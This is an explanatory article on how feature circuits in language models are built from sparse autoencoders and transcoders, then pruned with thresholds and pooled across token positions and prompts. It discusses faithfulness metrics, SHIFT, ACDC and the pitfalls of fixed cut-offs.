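# How feature circuits are pruned and aggregated across tokens and prompts

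## What a feature circuit is and why it has to be cut down

A feature circuit is a graph of the features inside a neural network that cause a particular output, with directed edges for the effects those features have on one another. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to break trained networks into parts a person can understand, and most of the work so far concerns language models. Even a short sentence can produce a graph with thousands of nodes and millions of edges. Nobody can read a graph that large, so researchers prune it, and papers show only the small part that remains. How far to trust a circuit depends a good deal on how they pruned it.

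### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each token position, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, and the model's layers add to it one after another. Each layer consists of attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The numbers these parts produce on a given input are their activations, and a neuron is a single unit of the MLP.

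Neurons make poor nodes for a graph because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), is superposition: models may encode more features than they have dimensions, so each concept is spread across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the smearing. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the few that are not. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes a network with one hidden layer and a training penalty on the hidden activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small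 open language model, and wrote each activation x as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. The number f(x) in front of it is how active the feature is on this input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. People can often describe a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. For example, one feature shown by Marks and colleagues responds to words about nursing. On a 0–100 scale of interpretability, their raters gave randomly chosen SAE features an average of 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6, though the raters were machine-learning researchers, not a cross-section of the public.

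The leftover ε(x) accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues keep it in the graph as an error node, so that the parts still add up to what the model computed. An error node can have a large effect on the output, but it has no description.

SAEs decompose the activations at one point in the model, but they don't show how the MLP between two such points works, which makes circuits harder to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives an example. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish last names, located before an MLP, activates another feature after it. In other sentences, the Polish-names feature might be active while the later one is not, and the experiment would not reveal this. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It computes a sparse set of features from the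 MLP's input and uses them to predict the MLP's output, so the weights that link earlier features to later ones through the MLP are the same for every input.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, extended transcoders across layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Transcoders leave errors too. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 21.7 percent.

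A feature becomes a separate graph node at each token position where it is active. In "The secretaries near the cars", a sentence opening that Marks and colleagues used to study verb agreement, a feature for plural nouns could be active on both "secretaries" and "cars", which would make two nodes. Keeping them separate makes sense because "secretaries" determines whether the next word should be "has" or "have", while "cars" is a distraction. But it also means that the number of nodes grows with the length of the text.

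### Indirect effects and attribution graphs

Researchers build two different kinds of object from these nodes. The *circuit-tracer* paper (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building them, calls both feature circuits.

The version in Marks and colleagues starts from a metric, a single number whose change the circuit should explain. Their example is a pair of prompts, "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), with the metric

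m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

On the clean prompt a competent model prefers "is", so m is negative. Now pick one node a, run the model on "The teacher", and overwrite a with the value it has on "The teachers". Everything downstream of a recomputes. The indirect effect (IE) of the node is the resulting change in the metric:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

In an invented example, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.01, so m is about −3.0. If the overwriting changes these to 0.10 and 0.05, m rises to about −0.7, and the node has an indirect effect of +2.3. When a prompt has no natural partner, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead. The circuit includes nodes with a large effect in either direction, usually averaged over a dataset of prompts. Marks and colleagues use linear estimates of these effects because running the model separately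 for every node would take too long.

An attribution graph, the object in Ameisen and colleagues, needs only one prompt. Their running example is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They replace the MLPs with transcoder features, add the errors back in, and freeze two things at the values they had on this prompt: the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalise the vectors. What remains is linear between features, and the edge from a source node s to a target feature t is simply

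A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the candidate output tokens and for the errors.

An edge in an attribution graph is the direct effect of one node on another, whereas an indirect effect covers every downstream route from a node to the metric. The edges are exact only for a stand-in model. With errors restored and attention frozen, this model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt perfectly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that it computes the output in the same way. When they perturbed both models identically, the responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over the layers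 after that.

An attribution graph omits some of the model's computation even before it is pruned. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't include the reason the model attended to that word, because the attention pattern is treated as fixed. Inactive features get no node by default, even when their inactivity mattered. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so their causes are missing from the graph. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace the source of the model's refusal.

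### Faithfulness and completeness

To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers disable the rest of the model and check whether the behaviour remains. They disable, or ablate, a node by overwriting its activation with a value that carries no information about the particular input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the node's average over the dataset. Marks and colleagues compute this average separately for each token position when they test their agreement circuits. If a feature is equally active on every prompt in the dataset, mean ablation leaves it unchanged but zero ablation removes it. A circuit tested with mean ablation can therefore omit everything that is constant across the dataset without scoring worse.

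Write m(C) for the average metric when every node outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, m(M) for the full model, and m(∅) for the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues then define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The empty circuit is the baseline because a fully mean-ablated model still carries some information about the task in general, though none about the specific sentence. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. A score of 1 is ideal, but the score can go higher because some nodes push towards the wrong verb, and ablating them can make the circuit do better than the full model.

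Making a circuit small enough to read can greatly reduce its faithfulness. Marks and colleagues wanted to label every node by hand in their circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", so they kept only the 86 strongest. The labels suggest a sensible mechanism, in which the model detects the number of the subject and carries it past the clause to the verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, which means it accounts for only about a fifth of the performance that this mechanism is meant to explain. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to handle specific tokens and the test sentences contain different ones.

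Completeness asks the opposite question: with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, how much of the behaviour survives? Marks and colleagues measure it as the faithfulness of the complement, M∖C, and here the ideal is 0. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right verb, either of which would do. A circuit containing one of them could score close to 1 on faithfulness, and its complement would score close to 1 as well, which gives away the missing route. For verb agreement in Pythia-70M, ablating a handful of nodes from the feature circuits was enough to wipe out the model's performance, while the same damage took hundreds of neurons. (The "completeness score" that Ameisen and colleagues report for attribution graphs is a different quantity, to do with how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes.)

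Miller and co-authors, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness metrics are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method, so a score of 0.8 in one paper may not be equivalent to 0.8 in another.

### How big the raw graphs are

Transcoder features are sparse, but on the order of a hundred are still active at each token position. The averages for Anthropic's largest CLTs were 88 on the 18-layer model and 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a prompt of 20 tokens, the Haiku figure would give 4,700 feature nodes, which form about 11 million pairs. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards in the text, which rules out roughly half of these pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph can have millions of edges even for short prompts. After their standard pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands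 of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once.

Image generators have the same problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. For 51 target features in the image part of the model, the raw graphs averaged about 1.8 million edges. Merging positions reduced that to 274,000, and pruning then reduced it to about 21,000.

Feature circuits have to be cut down to save computation and memory as well as to make them readable. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with the length of the input, and that the table holding every node's effect on every other node grows much faster, until it is too big to compute or store comfortably. Their library therefore lets users cap the number of nodes it traces back from. Cutting is defensible only if most of the graph hardly matters, and Ameisen and colleagues say that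 a small subgraph typically accounts for most of the significant paths from input to output.

Researchers were pruning circuits before they began building them from features. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm for circuits made of coarser units such as attention heads and whole MLPs. ACDC works backwards from the output. At each edge it swaps in the value from a corrupted prompt, one where the behaviour is absent, and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact model (the KL divergence). If removing the edge raises that distance by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently. On GPT-2 Small, with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier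 manual work had found. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers with known algorithms, where it recovered the circuit perfectly using zeros but did poorly using values from corrupted prompts. The threshold rule is still in use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses ACDC rather than methods that rank edges by gradients, because at matched circuit sizes one of those methods recovered only 2–15 percent of the base model's accuracy on the larger models tested, against 79–99 percent for ACDC. But ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is manageable for 32,000 edges but impractical for several million.

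Researchers therefore shrink feature circuits in other ways. Thresholding removes nodes and edges with weak effects, and merging positions combines copies of the same feature at different tokens into one node. Grouping puts different features with the same role under one label, and combining across prompts merges many graphs into one.

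## Fixed cut-offs on node and edge effects (2024)

The simplest way to thin out a feature graph is to estimate how much each node changes the output and drop every node below a fixed value. Marks and colleagues did this in their March 2024 preprint, with one cut-off for nodes (T_N) and another for edges (T_E). Their SAEs covered the embeddings of Pythia-70M and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of its six layers. That makes 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, or about 620,000 candidate features at every token position. Most of these are inactive on any one token, but an average of about 1,860 are still active.

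The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and the patch prompt, and store the metric and the value of every feature and error term.
2. Backpropagate from the metric to get its gradient at each node, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the node's value changes.
3. Use the gradients to estimate each node's indirect effect, average the estimates over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds T_N in absolute value.
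4. Estimate the effects of the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way.
5. Keep the edges whose effect exceeds T_E in absolute value.

### Estimating the effect of a node

To measure an indirect effect exactly, one has to run the model again with that node overwritten. Attribution patching, which Marks and colleagues took from earlier work, replaces the extra run with a straight-line estimate:

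IE_atp = ∇ₐm (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the slope of the metric at the node's clean value, and the bracket is how much that value would change. In an invented example, the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit of a feature's activation, and the activation goes from 0 on "The teacher" to 3 on "The teachers", so the estimated effect is 0.4 × 3 = +1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node in the model at once.

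A linear estimate can be inaccurate if the slope changes along the way. For example, a feature might have almost no influence until its activation passes 1 and a strong influence after that. The slope at 0 would then make it look irrelevant. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 prompts and found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but underestimated the effects of nodes in the layer-0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. With a fixed cut-off, such an underestimate can remove an important node from the circuit.

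They therefore used a method based on integrated gradients, which takes the slope at several points between the two values and averages them:

IE_ig = (1/N) · Σ_α ∇ₐm (at a = α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here N is 10 and α runs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At α = 0 the node has its patch value, and at α = 0.9 it is nine-tenths of the way back to its clean value. The preprint's formula lacks the factor 1/N, which Marks and colleagues included in their ICLR 2025 version. Anyone who coded the preprint's formula literally would get effects ten times too large and need a T_N ten times higher to get the same circuit.

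The better estimate takes more compute, and the amount grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Depth matters because two nodes can't share a run if one is downstream of the other, since changing the upstream node would also change the downstream one. For prompts without a partner, both formulas still work with 0 in place of a_patch.

An SAE's error term is the original activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. If the software differentiates through that subtraction, any change in a feature alters the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute feature gradients. They then pass the gradient around the SAE unchanged, so that nodes in earlier layers still get the right values.

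### Estimating the effect of an edge

The weight of an edge is the part of the upstream node's effect on the metric that goes directly into the downstream node. Call the upstream node u and the downstream node d. If they belong to adjacent components, such as the residual stream and the MLP that reads from it, the estimate in Marks and colleagues is

IE(u→d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

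The factors, from right to left, are how far u moves, how much d changes per unit of u, and how much the metric changes per unit of d.

Edges from one layer's residual stream to the next layer's need a correction. Part of what u does to d passes through attention and MLP features in between, and those routes have edges of their own. The preprint therefore subtracts them:

IE(u→d) = ∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σ_k ∇_k d · ∇_u k) · (u_patch − u_clean)

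where k runs over the intermediate nodes.

Suppose u increases by 1, each unit of u raises d by 0.5 in total, and each unit of d raises the metric by 2. Without the correction, the edge from u to d would have a weight of 1.0. But u also raises an MLP feature k by 0.6, and each unit of k raises d by 0.5, so 0.3 of the 0.5 comes through k. Subtracting this leaves a direct effect of 0.2 on d, which gives the edge a weight of 0.4. The edge from u to k has a weight of 0.6, assuming that k affects the metric only through d. The two outgoing edges add up to u's total effect of 1.0. Without the correction they would add up to 1.6, and some edges would pass T_E only because the method had counted the same influence twice.

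The published version isolates the direct part differently, by computing the gradient of d with respect to u while holding all the intermediate nodes constant. An error in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, so a naive calculation of the edges into an error node would need a backward pass for each number. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues first multiply the vector by the metric's gradient to get a single number, then differentiate that number in one pass.

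A node's effect is divided among its outgoing edges, so single edges tend to have weaker effects than nodes. Marks and colleagues usually set the edge cut-off, T_E, at a tenth of the node cut-off, T_N.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

The main test used four kinds of subject-verb agreement, with prompts ranging from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a distracting noun between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Marks and colleagues built circuits at a range of values of T_N and measured the faithfulness of each on sentence pairs not used to find it. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while with neurons the same procedure needed about 1,500 to account for half. The published version added Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model with 26 layers, where the corresponding figures were 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons.

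These scores leave out the first third of the model (everything before layer 2 in Pythia-70M), so they do not test whether the cut-off kept the right nodes there.

The node counts also make the circuits look simpler than they are, because an error node counts as one node even though it holds everything the SAE missed at that point. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an error node with a single neuron is unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach, so some of the small feature circuits' faithfulness comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

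Later work also weakens the comparison with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on the same agreement benchmark. Marks and colleagues used a different test, recovering half the performance, and their 1,500 "neurons" included units of the residual stream and attention outputs as well as of the MLPs. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of the advantage they found for features came from how they selected and counted neurons.

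### The 86-node circuit

The hand-labelled circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" was found with a T_N of 0.1 and a T_E of 0.01. It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, a score that seems at first to conflict with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance.

Part of the explanation is that Marks and colleagues chose this circuit for its small size rather than its faithfulness. According to the published version, they tuned the threshold to get a small circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2. They did the same for Gemma-2-2B, which gave 223 nodes and again a faithfulness of 0.21. For Gemma, that score is consistent with the claim that most of the performance requires 500 nodes, since the circuit has less than half that many.

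In Pythia-70M, 86 nodes is so close to 100 that the choice of threshold can't fully explain the difference in faithfulness, and the main text doesn't explain the rest. The most likely reason is that the headline figure is an average over the four kinds of sentence. The paper plots a separate curve for each kind, and agreement across a relative clause plausibly takes more nodes than agreement in "The parents". Faithfulness may also rise steeply around that size. In either case, the headline figure does not describe the labelled circuit, whose faithfulness of 0.21 is the right measure of how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

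The small circuit was still informative in ways that faithfulness doesn't measure. Marks and colleagues used the same thresholds to build another circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars"), and the two circuits shared over 85 percent of their features. This is decent evidence that the model handles the two constructions in much the same way, although both circuits omit most of what the model does.

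### A circuit small enough to edit

A strict cut-off is most useful when a person has to inspect every remaining node. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

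With T_N at 0.1 and T_E at 0.01, the circuit behind the classifier's answers had 67 features. The researchers read example passages for each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They kept the others, including one for words about nursing. Setting the 55 features to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 percent and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Retraining the classifier's last step on the same biased data then raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 percent, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0). Removing 55 randomly chosen features instead had almost no effect.

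This result is also evidence that few gender features fell below the cut-off T_N. If many had, the classifier would have kept using them after the edit, and its accuracy on gender would have stayed well above chance. In Gemma-2-2B, removing 43 of 46 features lowered accuracy on gender from 81.9 to 51.5 percent. Accuracy on profession rose to only 76.0 percent before retraining and 95.0 percent after, so the edit had removed some useful information along with the gender cues.

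The features that survived pruning were also easier to interpret than most. Raters gave the 30 with the largest effects on the profession task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the top 30 in the relative-clause task and 52.8 for random features. But the edit didn't use the edges, so the experiment supports using T_N but doesn't test T_E.

### Why a cut-off does not transfer

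An effect is a change in the metric, so the thresholds T_N and T_E are in the metric's units. Two follow-up papers from 2024 used the same method with different metrics, so the same threshold value means different things in each.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" forces the reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause. Their metric was the probability of the first continuation minus that of the second. For Pythia-70M, they kept features with effects above 0.1 and edges with effects above 0.001.

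Marks and colleagues had also used 0.1 for some of their agreement circuits, but they define the agreement metric as a difference in log probabilities (although one of their tables shows it with plain probabilities), so 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 11 percent in the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. Hanna and Mueller use plain probabilities, so 0.1 is a shift of ten percentage points. If a feature doubles the probability of "was" from 0.02 to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the log-probability metric changes by 0.69, far above the cut-off, but the plain-probability metric changes by only 0.02 and the feature is dropped.

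*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a different metric, the activation of one particular feature in Pythia-70M, to find what activates that feature. Cut-offs are therefore in units of activation. A node with an effect of 0.4 accounts for 20 percent of the target feature's activation if that activation is usually 2, but only 2 percent if it is usually 20.

The thresholds in these papers vary widely, even when the metric is the same. All rows below except the last are from Marks and colleagues.

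| Model | Behaviour | Metric | T_N | T_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase | Difference in log probability | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Simple agreement, and agreement within a relative clause | Difference in log probability | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement across a relative clause | Difference in log probability | 0.073 | 0.007 |
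| Gemma-2-2B | Simple agreement, and agreement across a prepositional phrase | Difference in log probability | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70M | Telling professors from nurses | Negative log probability of the label | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Continuing a numbered list | Negative log probability of the next token | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-70M | Predicting "to" before a verb | Negative log probability of the next token | 0.25 | 0.001 |
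| Pythia-70M | Garden-path sentences (Hanna and Mueller) | Difference in probability | 0.1 | 0.001 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the node threshold for agreement across a prepositional phrase is nearly seven times the one for agreement across a relative clause, although the two circuits share over 85 percent of their features. Marks and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to keep the number of nodes manageable for annotation while still showing the full range of feature types. The thresholds therefore mostly reflect how many nodes someone was prepared to label, so the relative sizes of two circuits don't show which behaviour is simpler.

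Keeping the threshold fixed doesn't make circuits comparable either. Hanna and Mueller used the same model and cut-offs for two kinds of garden-path sentence. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", they got 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. For the type with the politician, they got 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. They write that a faithfulness close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B. They had labelled every feature in both circuits by hand, so circuits of that size would have taken several times as much work. They claim to have described only the most influential features of the mechanism.

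Single-node effects are not shares of a total, so 155 features can each have an effect above 0.1 on a metric that ranges from −1 to 1. Five features in a chain can each pass on the same influence, and each then gets credit for all of it. Features that push in opposite directions can also have large effects that mostly cancel out. For the same reasons, one cannot infer from T_N what fraction of the behaviour the discarded nodes carried. Cut-offs based on a cumulative share of influence, which came into use in 2025, address this more directly.

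### Absolute and signed cut-offs

Marks and colleagues compare the absolute value of each effect with T_N, although their overview diagram leaves out the absolute-value bars. Hanna and Mueller also omit the bars from their written rule, but their circuits contain features of both signs. A signed cut-off would keep only the nodes that push the metric in one direction.

Hanna and Mueller tested whether a model represents one reading of a garden-path sentence or several. They found that most of the active features favoured one reading while some favoured the other, and concluded that the model represents both at once. A signed cut-off would have hidden this result, one of their main ones, because only features of one sign would have stayed in the graph.

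The sign of an effect is also easy to get backwards. Marks and colleagues define a feature's effect as the metric after the feature is set to zero minus the metric before, so a feature that raises the metric has a negative effect. Hanna and Mueller's formula multiplies the activation by the slope, which gives the same feature a positive effect. However, their circuit diagram follows the first convention, since its negative features are the ones that promote the garden-path reading. An absolute cut-off gives the same circuit under either convention, but a signed cut-off applied under the wrong one would keep the features that work against the behaviour.

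But a cut-off on absolute values does not ensure that the circuit keeps positive and negative effects in balance, which may be how a circuit can reach a faithfulness of 3.48. In a hypothetical case, some features add 5 to the metric and others subtract 4, so the full model is 1 above the baseline. A circuit that keeps 4 of the positive part but only 0.5 of the negative part scores 3.5. Negative effects spread over many weak features are especially easy to lose, because each falls below T_N on its own.

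The published method averages a node's effects over the dataset before taking the absolute value. So a node with an effect of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half averages 0 and is pruned, even though it is important on every prompt.

### Causes that fall below the threshold

An effect can be the wrong criterion for pruning even when it is measured perfectly. Mueller re-examined the circuit that Marks and colleagues had found for continuing numbered lists. It includes a layer 3 attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the feature has no incoming edges, so the circuit doesn't show how the model gets from the numbers in the prompt to the idea of a sequence.

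When Mueller made this feature's activation the target, the resulting circuit included nodes and edges that the original lacked. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, those in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. In a second route, features active on all commas lead to features active only on commas within lists of numbers. Mueller explains more generally that one node can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has little effect on the output. A cut-off based on the final metric removes the first node, even if it explains why the second is active.

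Lowering T_N would bring back some of these nodes, but also clutter. Mueller's new circuit also contained features for numbers in a particular citation format, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model counts. He recommends keeping some nodes that matter only locally and using more varied prompts to filter out the accidental ones.

Redundancy causes a different kind of omission. Suppose either of two features is enough to activate a third one fully. Removing one changes almost nothing while the other remains, so both have small measured effects and fall below T_N, even though removing them together would destroy the behaviour. Integrated gradients would not solve this, since the method changes one node at a time and leaves the other at its original value. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact case in large language models, where several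 causes of one effect usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Researchers had already documented a related case, in which backup attention heads take over when another head is ablated. To find such nodes, he suggests activating features where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating active ones, and searching over groups of nodes.

No cut-off on individual effects can take such combinations into account. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an alternative that optimises a binary mask to keep or drop each feature. According to the post, this works significantly better than thresholding estimates from attribution patching or integrated gradients, and one circuit reached 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. That count is not comparable with the 86 nodes in Pythia-70M, because the method used SAEs only in the residual stream at intervals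 through the model, while the 86 nodes include attention and MLP features from every part of the network.

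## Pooling effects over token positions and examples (2024–2025)

A feature has a separate effect at every token where it is active, on every prompt in the dataset. To decide whether it belongs in the circuit, researchers have to combine these effects into one score and compare it with the node threshold, T_N. How they combine the effects can determine whether the feature is kept.

### The 2024 rule

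Marks and colleagues used one formula for prompts that follow a template and another for ordinary text. Here, e(a, t, x) is the estimated effect of feature a at token position t on prompt x, and N is the number of prompts.

In templatic data, the same position plays the same role in every prompt. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the second word is always the subject. Each position therefore keeps its own node, and the node's score is its average effect over the prompts:

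E(a, t) = (1/N) · Σₓ e(a, t, x)

The node stays in the circuit if |E(a, t)| exceeds T_N.

Ordinary text has no such alignment. The fifth word of one biography might be a job title and the fifth word of the next a preposition, so an average over "position 5" would be meaningless. For such data, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all the positions in a prompt and then average over prompts:

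E(a) = (1/N) · Σₓ Σₜ e(a, t, x)

The feature now has a single node, which stays if |E(a)| exceeds T_N. Edges follow the same two rules.

The subject-verb agreement circuits use the first formula, and the classifier circuit that Marks and colleagues edited with SHIFT uses the second, so their sizes are not directly comparable. A feature that matters at two positions counts as two nodes in the 86-node agreement circuit, while each of the 67 features in the classifier circuit counts once, however many words of a biography it responds to.

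The thresholds aren't equivalent either, although T_N is 0.1 in both cases. A feature in the agreement circuit has to reach 0.1 at one position, but in the classifier circuit its small effects across a whole biography can add up to 0.1. For example, a feature with an effect of 0.004 on each of 30 words would total 0.12 and stay in. The second formula therefore favours features that are active on many tokens, and it gives more weight to long texts because they have more positions to sum.

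Summing still makes sense because the effects are linear estimates, and under a linear approximation their sum over positions is the effect of changing the feature everywhere at once. SHIFT makes this kind of change when it switches a feature off for the whole text. Choosing which features to remove from a classifier therefore requires the total effect, but explaining how the model reaches its answer also requires knowing where each effect occurs, which the total doesn't show.

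### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose T_N is 0.1 and a feature has an effect of +0.30 at one position and −0.28 at another, on every prompt. If each position has its own node, both nodes pass the threshold. If the effects are added before the threshold is applied, the feature's score is 0.02 and it is dropped from the circuit.

A feature could plausibly behave like this in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A feature for the name "John" might make "John" a candidate answer at its first mention. At the second mention, the same feature might count against "John", because the giver is unlikely to be the recipient. A circuit that omitted both effects would leave out much of how the model tells the two names apart.

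Averaging over prompts can also hide a feature that has a large effect on only a few of them. Suppose a feature has an effect of 0.5 on one prompt in ten and no effect on the others. Its average effect is 0.05, which is below T_N, even though 0.5 is five times the threshold. Keeping the positions separate doesn't help, because both formulas average over prompts.

When every prompt has the same length, adding up the position averages E(a, t) gives exactly the pooled score E(a), because sums and means can be taken in either order. Absolute values and thresholds do not commute with sums, so it matters a great deal whether they are applied before or after adding. In the first example, taking absolute values before adding gives 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58, and taking them afterwards gives 0.02.

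The table applies four scoring rules to invented features, with T_N set to 0.1. The last row is the case from the previous section in which a feature pushes in opposite directions on different prompts.

| Effect of the feature | Positions separate, average over prompts | Sum over positions, average, then absolute value | Sum over positions, absolute value, then average | Absolute value first, then sum and average |
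|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 and −0.28 at two positions, every prompt | 0.30 and 0.28: both kept | 0.02: dropped | 0.02: dropped | 0.58: kept |
| +0.04 at each of five positions, every prompt | 0.04 each: all dropped | 0.20: kept | 0.20: kept | 0.20: kept |
| +0.5 at one position, one prompt in ten | 0.05: dropped | 0.05: dropped | 0.05: dropped | 0.05: dropped |
| +0.5 at one position on half the prompts, −0.5 there on the rest | 0: dropped | 0: dropped | 0.5: kept | 0.5: kept |

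The third column shows the rule that Marks and colleagues use for ordinary text. Taking absolute values earlier never lowers a score, so at a fixed threshold it never makes the circuit smaller. However, small estimation errors of opposite sign no longer cancel, so a feature that is active on hundreds of tokens can build up a high score from noise. The score also no longer estimates the effect of removing the feature.

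None of these rules keeps a feature that matters on only one prompt in ten. Applying the threshold to each prompt separately would find the feature on that prompt, but the researcher would then have to decide how many prompts a feature must appear on to belong in the combined circuit. The same choice arises when merging attribution graphs. The researcher could instead split the dataset into groups of prompts that rely on the same features, but this requires knowing in advance which prompts those are.

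### Circuits that contain several mechanisms

Even a combined circuit that keeps every important feature may not describe how the model processes any single prompt. Marks and colleagues encountered this problem when they built circuits for behaviours that no person had selected.

They started from ordinary text and grouped passages with a clustering method published by Michaud and co-authors in 2023. Variants of the method compare passages by Pythia-70M's internal activations, gradients, or both, so passages are grouped together when the model seems to process them similarly. They then built a circuit for each cluster, pooling the effects with the formula for ordinary text. This produced thousands of circuits with almost no human involvement.

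Cluster 382 contains passages in which the next token continues a numerical sequence. Its circuit combines two kinds of mechanism, although the behaviour looks like a single one. General succession features promote the next item in a sequence, while several narrow induction features respond to repeated patterns. One induction feature responds when "A" appears again after an earlier "A3", and it copies information from the "3". Together with a succession feature, it leads the model to predict "4".

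In cluster 475, the next token is "to" before a verb. One feature promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, such as "tried" in "She tried". Another activates on the objects of verbs and prepositions, such as "him" in "They asked him", and also promotes "to" (both phrases are invented examples). Marks and colleagues conclude that the model has two distinct ways of determining whether "to" fits, and that both clusters are unions of distinct mechanisms.

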